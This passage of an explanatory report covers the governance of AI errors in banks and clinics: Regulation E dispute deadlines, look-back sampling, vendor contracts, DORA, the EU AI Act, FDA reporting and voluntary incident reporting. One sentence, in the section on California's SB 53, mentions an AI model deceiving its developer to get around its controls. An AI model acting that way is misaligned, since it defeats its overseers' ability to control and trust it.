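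A bank still has most of its other obligations for systems the guidance excludes. Under the footnote, banks' own risk management should determine the controls for these systems, and consumer law applies whatever the technology. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) also issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Under this framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even for simple software. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

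According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may set escalation thresholds based on the possible consequences, monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and report incidents and customer remediation internally. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but they can use it to anticipate what an examiner might ask.

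The regulators also promised to formally request comments on banks' use of AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced SR 26-2 in April, said this "request for information" would come "in the near future". It was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which lists bulletins up to 2 December, doesn't include it, so it had probably not appeared nearly eight months after the promise.

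### Is the exclusion useful flexibility or a gap?

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives the more favourable explanation, that regulators left generative AI out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework. The 2011 guidance suited statistical models that a bank could test once and then monitor. Applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the change because it left room for responsible innovation. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also argued in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) that the exclusion was not a retreat and that the request for information gave the industry a chance to shape what comes next. Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already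 have some of the tools they need.

Critics accept that the old framework fitted badly but object that nothing replaced it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, says the 2011 guidance gave every model a named owner, an independent validator and performance limits. When several AI agents work in a chain, one agent's wrong output becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The article predicts that examiners will ask about effective challenge anyway, so banks will have to answer without knowing what a good answer is. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal regulators.

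The critics are right that effective challenge doesn't depend on the technology. A language model may change every few months, but the person who reviews its labels still needs to know the law and be able to get the labels changed. The regulators could easily have said so. Even so, extending SR 26-2 to language models would not have bound banks, which may ignore it even for the models it covers. The bigger worry may be the fallback, action against unsafe or unsound practices. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

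PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that regulators have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The exclusion matters less for the disputed charge than either side suggests, because Regulation E sets the bank's duties to the customer. It would matter more for an error that breaks no specific rule, such as a chatbot's poor but legal advice about savings accounts.

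### The disputed charge: what the operator sees

Suppose the customer writes in the app on Monday 2 March 2026: "I don't recognise the $84 charge from Friday. Can someone please look at this?" He paid nothing that Friday, but someone else used his debit card details in a shop. The AI files his message as a service complaint, and the bank aims to answer complaints within 15 business days.

| Date | What the operator's screen shows | What Regulation E requires |
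|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | New complaint, 15 business days left | The bank receives the notice and must investigate promptly |
| Monday 16 March | On target, 5 business days left | Last day to reach a decision or credit the $84 provisionally |
| Monday 23 March | Complaint answered on time | The bank is a week late |

The wrong label has replaced a legal deadline with an internal target, so the bank can meet the target every time and still break the law. The message reaches a specialist only because the bank always escalates messages about payments the customer doesn't recognise.

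The operator then sends every complaint that mentions a payment to the disputes team until someone finds the cause. The operator also saves the message, the label and any automatic reply. The time of receipt is especially important because the legal deadlines count from it. If the software records only when a message entered its current queue, moving the message to the disputes queue on 23 March will make the case look new.

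Somebody should also block the card at once, since a thief may still be using it.

### What the compliance officer sees

The compliance officer reads the same message as a legal document. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, the part of Regulation E on disputed payments, a notice of error must let the bank identify the customer and the account, indicate why the customer thinks there is an error, and give the error's type, date and amount as far as possible. The bank must normally receive it within 60 days of sending the statement that first shows the payment. The customer was logged in to the app, gave the amount and the day, and wrote three days after the payment, so his message qualifies.

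The bank might object that it accepts disputes only by phone. Regulation E lets a bank require notice at a particular number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for referring customers there when they try another way. If the AI filed the customer's message as a complaint without referring him to the phone line, that objection would fail.

The customer's "I don't recognise" could mean that he didn't make the payment or that he doesn't know the name on the statement. Regulation E treats the first as an unauthorised transfer and the second as a request for clarification. Both count as errors and have the same ten-day deadline, but a bank can settle a request for clarification by sending the information, while it has to investigate an unauthorised transfer. The officer should assume he didn't make the payment until he has seen the details and says otherwise.

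Small differences in wording matter for other messages too:

| Message about a debit card or bank account | Does it start the error procedure? |
|---|---|
| "What is this $84 charge?" | Yes, as a request for clarification |
| "You took my payment twice, and your app is useless" | Yes, as an incorrect transfer, however angry the customer is |
| "Did my electricity payment go through?" | No, if the customer isn't alleging an error |
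| "I've lost my card" | Only if the customer also suspects that someone has used it |
| "Please send me another copy of this receipt for my taxes" | No |

The same words about a credit card would fall under Regulation Z, which has different deadlines, so an operator could not have written this table.

The officer writes the expected safe output as "error notice, possible unauthorised transfer, received 2 March, decide or credit by 16 March". If the bank needs more than the ordinary ten business days, it can take up to 45 days from receipt of the notice, or 90 days if the reported error involves a purchase at a shop's card terminal, a transfer that began outside the US, or a payment within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account. For new accounts, the bank also has 20 business days instead of ten.

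To use the longer period, the bank must credit the disputed amount, with any interest due, within the first ten business days. It then has two business days to tell the customer. If the bank reasonably believes the payment was unauthorised and has met the conditions for holding a customer liable, it may hold back up to $50, so this customer might get only $34 for now. Once the bank reaches a decision, it has one business day to correct an error and three to report the result.

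For this customer, 90 days would have run until 31 May. But the bank didn't give him the credit on time, and the longer period depends on that credit, so the compliance officer can't rely on the extra weeks. She should have the bank either credit his account at once and bring the investigation forward, or repay him, since Regulation E allows a final correction without an investigation.

She should also read the AI's automatic reply. In *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, Sonbuchner (2025), an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, lists common violations. They include refusing to start an investigation until the customer has tried to settle the matter with the merchant, visited a branch or filed a police report. If the AI's standard reply to complaints about shops is "Please contact the merchant first", the bank has a second violation in addition to the first. Sonbuchner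 advises compliance officers to check how disputes are passed on from every channel, including tellers, receptionists and email inboxes for feedback. That check should also cover an AI that sorts app messages.

### Why did the AI choose "complaint"?

Rerunning the message can locate the cause, as in the refill case. Suppose the AI labels the original message a complaint in all 20 runs, but a dispute in all 20 when the officer adds "I want to dispute this". The instruction turns out to define a dispute as a message in which the customer "asks to open a dispute". Somebody copied that definition from the disputes team's web form, where every customer has already clicked a button to open one.

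Regulation E doesn't require customers to ask for anything by name, so the definition is wrong for the whole app. The operator could replace it in a minute with "mentions a payment that the customer questions, or says is wrong or missing". The compliance officer has to approve the wording, and she should test it on the messages in the table above before it goes live.

### Counting the customers

If the definition had been live for 40 weeks, the bank might have 50,000 messages from that period labelled as complaints. The operator reruns them with the new definition, and 1,500 are now labelled as disputes. Compliance staff read these in about 50 hours, at two minutes each, and confirm that 900 are disputes.

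They also read a random 500 of the other 48,500 and find two more disputes. That suggests about 194 disputes among those 48,500, but with only two found, the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 700. An estimate like this is enough to decide whether the AI needs fixing, but the bank needs people's names to pay them back.

Reading every remaining message would take more than 1,600 hours. The bank could search its account records for complaints followed by a replaced card, a second complaint or a refund from a merchant. It could then write to everyone else whose message the AI filed as a complaint and ask whether they had reported a payment that nobody dealt with. The records search has to come first because some customers won't reply.

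Staff can mistake a timely report for a late one in this search. Suppose a customer reported a charge after 20 days, heard nothing, and wrote again after 70. If staff find only the second message, they may reject it for missing the 60-day limit, although the bank had received notice in time. Staff also need to look for charges made after the first message, since the bank could have blocked the card by then but didn't.

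Regulation E's error procedure starts only when a customer gives notice, so an error that the bank discovers by itself doesn't trigger it. All 900 customers whose disputes were misfiled did give notice, and finding their messages later in a look-back doesn't restart their deadlines.

### What the policy tier decides

Senior managers have to choose a rule for messages that mention a payment without clearly disputing it. Suppose a bank gets 300 of these a week, and 60 turn out to be disputes. Opening a full investigation for all 300 would take 50 hours, at ten minutes per message. Waiting for customers to clarify would take less time but risks missing deadlines, since a bank is not allowed to delay an investigation while it waits for a written statement.

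A better rule is to open an error case for all 300 at once and send each customer the merchant's name, the place and the time, with a button for "I didn't make this payment". This meets the bank's duty to those who only wanted an explanation. If all 60 customers who are disputing a payment click the button, staff spend ten hours a week on investigations instead of 50. Some may not click, and a customer who has already said that a payment wasn't his shouldn't have to repeat it, so messages like that should go straight to an investigator.

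Redress also needs a decision. Investigating an old dispute takes time, and US law puts the burden on the bank to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Suppose an investigation costs $60 and experience suggests that 80% of such claims are valid. Investigating saves money only in the other 20% of cases, so it is worth its cost when

0.2 × disputed amount > $60

which means for amounts above $300. For the $84 charge, an investigation would save an average of $16.80 and cost $60, so the bank should just pay. Normally a policy of paying small claims without checking would attract false ones, but here the messages are already in the archive and nobody can add to them.

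The bank should check for merchant refunds before it pays. Once it has told a customer that a credit is final, it generally can't take the money back, even if it later learns that the merchant had also refunded him. The bank also has to repay what the error cost him in interest and fees. If the missing $84 pushed his account below zero and the bank charged a $35 overdraft fee, it owes him $119 plus any interest.

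Finally, the managers decide whether the AI may keep labelling complaints, and who is accountable for that decision. The compliance officer can recommend a limit, for example no more than one missed dispute in 1,000 complaints, but she shouldn't have to accept the remaining risk for the bank. Internal audit returns some months later, takes its own sample of complaints and rejected claims, and checks whether disputes now arrive in time and whether the 900 customers got their money.

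Much of this depends on planning that many banks haven't done. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, calls for a rehearsed plan that names who has the authority to stop the AI, what triggers a stop, what replaces the AI, and who tells the regulator and the customer. He doesn't consider a kill switch a control unless the bank has tested it in production.

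### Reviewers who stop looking

Banks often rely on a person to check the AI's work, but some bankers have begun to doubt this is enough. Crosman reports in *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that bank leaders worry about "automation complacency", in which staff miss mistakes because the AI is right most of the time. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, lists automation bias among the main subjects of its 2026 index of AI risk in US banking.

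This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how many errors bank staff miss. There is better evidence from outside banking on why people miss them. SERVSIG, a network of researchers who study services, describes six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers. People skipped checks mainly because nobody held them accountable for checking, rather than because they trusted the AI too much or lacked skill. If the same is true in banks, making a named person accountable for disputes missed in the complaints queue will help more than extra training on Regulation E.

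A bank could plant errors to measure how many its staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon and records whether the screener notices. The bank could add 50 invented disputes to a month's complaints. If staff catch 35, their catch rate is 70%, and if it drops to 50% a few months later, the bank is warned without a customer having to lose money first. Invented disputes are probably easier to recognise than real ones, so the catch rate for real ones may be lower.

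### The UK and Singapore

British regulators also doubt that a human reviewer is a sufficient safeguard. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), Alexander reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider banks' overall accountability more important than human review. The UK already makes named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a bank's business. If the app's AI misfiles disputes, a regulator can ask the responsible manager what they did to prevent it.

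The UK has preferred to apply existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happens, and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026. The Bank of England's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, cover AI models without an exclusion like the one in SR 26-2. Only banks that use their own models to calculate capital have to follow them.

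Some older British rules suit AI errors well. The FCA requires firms to look for root causes that their complaints share, correct them, and consider whether customers who never complained also lost out, which is close to a legal duty to carry out a look-back. The deadline for the disputed charge would also be much shorter in the UK. A bank there must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after the customer reports it, unless it suspects the customer of fraud, so the refund would be late by Wednesday if the message sat in the wrong queue.

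Singapore has gone further towards writing rules for AI. In November 2025 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly include generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. An AI that labels disputes would rate higher if its labels decided who reads each dispute than if they were used in a weekly report. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk, so they carry more weight than SR 26-2.

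### DORA's numerical thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It deals with failures of computer systems in general, and it replaces much of the judgement about severity with numbers. A 2024 regulation sets the thresholds for a "major" incident. The incident must affect critical services and, unless it involves a certain kind of malicious intrusion, also meet at least two of six criteria:

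| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | For example, more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical function |
| Cost | More than €100,000 in costs and losses |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Data | A loss that harms the firm's objectives or its ability to follow the rules |
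| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from clients |

The two client thresholds make the rule workable for firms of any size. For a small bank with 5,000 app users, 10% is only 500 people. Above a million users, 100,000 is the lower threshold, so an error that affects more than 100,000 people counts even if they are a small percentage of a very large bank's users.

Under DORA, incidents that aren't major on their own also count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms have to check for such groups every month. A bank could use the same rule for its AI errors, even outside the EU.

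If an EU bank had the same 900 misfiled disputes among two million app users, the number of clients affected would be far below both client thresholds. But the error lasted 40 weeks, well over 24 hours, and the refunds, fees and staff time could easily exceed €100,000, so it could meet two criteria.

An AI error that exceeds DORA's thresholds for a major incident might still not count as an incident. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. When the AI files a dispute as a complaint, the systems are secure and running normally, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that no incident has occurred. The bank's own triggers therefore need to cover wrong outputs as well as system failures.

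## When must the vendor or a regulator be told?

Suppose the clinic corrects its instruction about refill requests and the labels improve. Three months later, messages about breathlessness start appearing in the refill queue again, although nobody at the clinic has changed anything. The operator reruns the original message. The product labelled it "clinical" in 19 of 20 runs after the fix, but now does so in only eight. Something in the product has changed, and the clinic can't find out what without the vendor.

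### Who holds which evidence

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and contents of model updates | Vendor | Why the error came back |
| The vendor's own hidden instructions to the model | Vendor | Why the clinic's instruction no longer works |
| Detailed processing logs | Vendor | Whether the model received the whole message |
| Reports from other customers | Vendor | Whether the fault is in the product or only at this clinic |
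| The clinic's instruction and settings | Clinic | Whether the clinic caused the error itself |
| The message, the patient's record and what happened to her | Clinic | Whether the label was wrong, and how much harm it did |

The vendor may know that it installed a new model on 11 May and that the model did better on the vendor's tests, but it doesn't know that a patient with swollen ankles then waited two days for a nurse. It may also lack some of the technical evidence. If it rents its language model from another company, that company may have made the change, and the clinic has no contract with it.

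Updates are common even in products that regulators have reviewed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices on the US market, which found that 44.9% had received software-version updates. Public records only partly link those updates to later safety events, so a hospital often can't look up whether a new version caused trouble elsewhere.

The clinic should tell the vendor as soon as it suspects the product is at fault, without waiting for a full diagnosis, because other clinics may have the same fault. Telling the vendor is worthwhile even when the clinic caused the error. The clinic wrote the original instruction to label each message by its main request, but other customers may have written the same instruction, and only the vendor can warn them all.

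### What the contract should settle

Joyce and colleagues recommend that health systems require vendors to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety. They also want vendors to disclose any AI added to a product the hospital already uses, since a routine update can introduce a new AI tool. They call for a defined process for reporting safety concerns, in which the hospital's business owner works directly with the vendor to investigate.

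In a contract, this could become:

| Subject | What the clinic might ask for |
|---|---|
| Updates | Two weeks' notice, a description of what changed, and the right to go back to the old version |
| Evidence | A version number on every label, and logs that the vendor keeps for a year and preserves on request |
| Investigation | A named contact who replies within one working day, and a written finding that both sides can use |
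| Other customers | A warning to everyone on the same version once the vendor confirms a fault |
| Regulators | An agreement on who files which report, and no clause that stops either side from filing |

The periods are examples, but the one for logs matters. The clinic's look-back covered 26 weeks, so if the vendor had deleted its logs after 30 days, most of the evidence would have been gone before anyone noticed the error.

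The contract also has to specify how the clinic may share patients' messages with the vendor. The vendor can't reproduce the error from a description such as "a message about swelling", but the real message contains health information. The clinic could remove names and dates before sharing it, as long as it checks that the edited message still gets the wrong label.

A small clinic probably can't negotiate most of this with a large vendor. Its best chance is before it buys. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to favour vendors willing to be open about known risks and safety problems.

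### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

Vendors of electronic health records typically put a "hold-harmless" clause in their contracts, which leaves liability with the hospital. Ratwani described this practice at the March 2026 event, which Healthcare Innovation covered, and he sees something similar happening with AI. He added that some states are passing rules that put the burden on hospitals and other providers. If this continues, he expects it to limit how much AI they adopt. He wants responsibility to be shared, with everyone who contributes to a safety problem accountable for it.

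A hold-harmless clause doesn't normally stop an injured patient from suing the vendor. It is a promise between the hospital and the vendor, and depending on the wording, the hospital may have to cover the vendor's costs if the patient wins.

Ratwani works for a hospital group, and vendors have a reasonable argument too. A vendor doesn't choose the clinic's instructions and can't see whether anyone reads the refill queue. Making it pay for the original refill error would insure the clinic against its own mistake. But when the error returned in the example above, the vendor had changed the model without telling anyone. A blanket clause treats these two cases alike. It would be fairer to make the vendor responsible for undisclosed changes and for faults it knew about, and the clinic for its own instructions and for using the tool outside its intended purpose. That only works if the two sides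 can establish the cause, so who pays also depends on the clauses on evidence and investigation.

Liability affects how many errors get fixed. Suppose a fault costs each of 100 hospitals $5,000 a year and the vendor could repair it for $200,000. The repair would save the hospitals $500,000 in its first year. But with hold-harmless clauses the vendor bears none of the losses, and no single hospital would pay $200,000 to save $5,000. The vendor might still make the repair to keep its customers, but only if those customers know about the fault.

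A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon limit what such contracts can do. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person, and a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A hospital and a vendor can still agree on who ultimately bears the cost.

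### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

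The word "indirectly" matters for a message sorter because it has no direct contact with patients. If a wrong label delays a nurse's call and the patient ends up in intensive care, the label has indirectly led to serious harm.

The reporting duties cover "high-risk" AI. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer thinks the AI is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the AI and tell the vendor and the authorities, even if no one has been harmed.

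The vendor's duties are in *Article 73*. It must report as soon as it has established that the AI caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and in any case within these limits:

| Serious incident | Latest report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Most kinds, including serious harm to health | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |

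Suppose an EU clinic discovers on 3 June that a wrong label preceded a patient's admission to intensive care, and tells the vendor that day. The vendor must report the incident to the regulator no later than 18 June. A root cause analysis may well take longer, so the vendor can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

The vendor must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the AI in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that wants to repair a dangerous fault the same evening should first save a copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities.

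For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported through the EU's separate system for medical devices, which has similar deadlines.

Neither of the invented cases clearly involves high-risk AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and checks of people's creditworthiness, but not the sorting of bank complaints. The clinic's vendor would say that its product sorts ordinary messages and doesn't triage emergencies. AI on the list can still be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as classifying incoming documents, and poses no significant risk. A vendor that relies on this exemption must document its assessment. National authorities can ask to see that document, and the clinic should also ask to see it before buying the product.

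### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to delay most of its high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of vendors and deployers for AI on the high-risk list, including Article 26 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
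| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Vendors' incident reports under Article 73 | 2 August 2026 | Not moved |

Article 73 has applied since August 2026 because the amendment didn't change its date, but the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which AI is high-risk. A vendor could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that it has nothing to report. Lawyers are already debating how much the Act will cover. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

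Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after the new dates. A vendor that has sold at least one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. If the vendor puts a new language model in an old product, the exemption will depend on whether that counts as a significant change. AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a public hospital's system could come under the rules while an identical one at a private clinic stays exempt.

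The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems whose vendor, or another company in its group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. Those vendors report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to national authorities. Medical devices are one of several exceptions. A firm that builds a message sorter on a model from outside its group would still report to the national authority.

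The European Commission was due to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template almost two months late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*). No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Under Article 26, a deployer that can't reach the vendor takes on the reporting duties in Article 73. A clinic that plans to rely on its vendor should therefore know how to file a report itself.

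### Medical device reports in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports about medical devices, including software that legally counts as one. A hospital's duties differ from the manufacturer's:

| Who reports | What happened | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 calendar days | FDA |
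| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or one the FDA has specifically asked about | 5 working days | FDA |
| Hospital | A death | 10 working days | FDA and the manufacturer |
| Hospital | A serious injury | 10 working days | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| Hospital | A malfunction that injured nobody | No duty | Voluntary |

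The duty to tell the vendor or a regulator begins when information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the event. Proof is not required, and filing a report is not an admission that the device did so.

The manufacturer must report some near misses, which is an advantage over rules that apply only after harm. But the manufacturer can report a malfunction only if it learns of it, and the hospital doesn't have to disclose one that injured nobody. The hospital's duties also apply to nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres, but not to physicians' offices. If the invented clinic is legally a physicians' office, it has no duty to report even a death.

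A larger gap is that much of the AI in hospitals isn't a medical device. US law excludes administrative support software, as well as some decision-support software that lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Joyce and colleagues note that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside any federal regulation. Ambient scribes, which 37% of respondents to ECRI's survey had encountered, are usually unregulated if they only draft notes.

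The refill sorter is probably a device too, but whether software counts as one depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it for. If the vendor sells it for sorting paperwork and the clinic uses its labels to decide which patients a nurse reads about first, the clinic has chosen the dangerous use itself, and the vendor may have no duty to report what happens as a result.

### What the FDA's reports have taught

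Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could learn about AI errors from these reports. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (npj Digital Medicine), they read 429 reports about devices that use AI and judged that AI had possibly contributed to 108 of the events (25.2%). Another 148 reports (34.5%) didn't contain enough information to tell, so the share with a possible AI contribution could be anywhere from a quarter to about 60%.

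The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers devices from before language models spread through hospitals. Other analyses, summarised by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, have found similar problems. One from 2023 examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. A 2026 study found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, or 4.8%. A recall shows that a device had a fault, but the fault may have been in a cable or a screen rather than in the AI.

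Sebin and Karaman Sebin give two main reasons why so little can be learned from the reports. The reports rarely show whether a problem came from the AI, the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow or the user. They also don't record how often people used the device, so the number of reports can be misleading. For example, a product with 40 reports from two million hospital uses would have four times as many reports as a product with ten from 100,000 uses, but only one-fifth the rate.

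A hospital can't fix the second problem in a single report, but it can help with the first by attaching the operator's evidence file and the safe output the specialist expected. An FDA reader could then at least tell whether AI was involved.

### Banks and developers of the largest models

A US bank has no general duty to tell a regulator that its AI misfiled a dispute. A rule in force since 2022 requires banks to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer-security incident, and requires their service providers to warn them about major disruptions. A mislabelled message probably doesn't have to be reported under this rule, or under DORA in the EU. The bank has the same duties to the customer under Regulation E whether or not it reports the error.

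California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models, not to the hospitals and banks that use them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law targets catastrophes, meaning events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

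Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that many incidents fall below those thresholds, such as a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. Most of SB 53's triggers also require that harm has occurred, but a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody has been hurt. No plausible version of the refill error would have to be reported under SB 53.

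### Voluntary routes

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network is the most obvious place for a US clinic to report the refill error. ECRI has taken confidential reports about medical devices free of charge since 1972. In August 2026 it expanded the network to cover AI explicitly, so the clinic doesn't have to work out whether its message sorter is a medical device. The network accepts reports of wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour in clinical or operational use, whether or not the error reached a patient.

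ECRI's clinicians and engineers sort and investigate the reports, then tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators with advice on reducing the risk. ECRI can warn a vendor's other customers even if the vendor doesn't. But it has no legal power to make a vendor hand over its logs, and it hears only about errors that somebody has recognised. A report to ECRI doesn't replace one the law requires, and ECRI asks hospitals to use the mandatory channels as well.

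Hospitals also report safety events to patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse them. Federal confidentiality rules generally keep these reports out of lawsuits, which makes it easier for hospitals to be frank. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance encouraging voluntary reporting of this kind for AI safety events, without identifying the patients or hospitals involved. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts near misses, unsafe recommendations and declining performance as safety events, which is much broader than the FDA's list. Hospitals are not legally required to follow the guidance.

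Because these reports are confidential, a clinic choosing a vendor can't read the ones other clinics have filed. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI errors, so that hospitals have less to fear from being open. They also mention user groups run by vendors, such as Epic's, where customers can compare their experiences. If a refill error recurs, asking such a group might be the fastest way to find out whether other clinics have seen it.

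Participating hospitals automatically send data on how certain AI tools perform to the American College of Radiology's registry, so the registry doesn't rely on anyone noticing an error. The college combines the data, tells each hospital its own results and looks for wider trends.

Pooling data across hospitals makes uncommon errors much easier to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of scans on which an AI misses something from 1% to 2%. A hospital that runs 200 scans a month would go from about two misses to four. Even without the update, it would see four or more in about one month in seven, so staff would probably not suspect a problem. Fifty such hospitals together would go from about 100 misses to 200, far more than chance could explain. A registry could detect that increase within a month, although it would still need the vendor to say what had changed.

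Radiology suits this kind of comparison because a radiologist usually writes a report on the same scan, which the registry can compare with the AI's result. A refill request often has no second opinion to collect unless a nurse has read the message.
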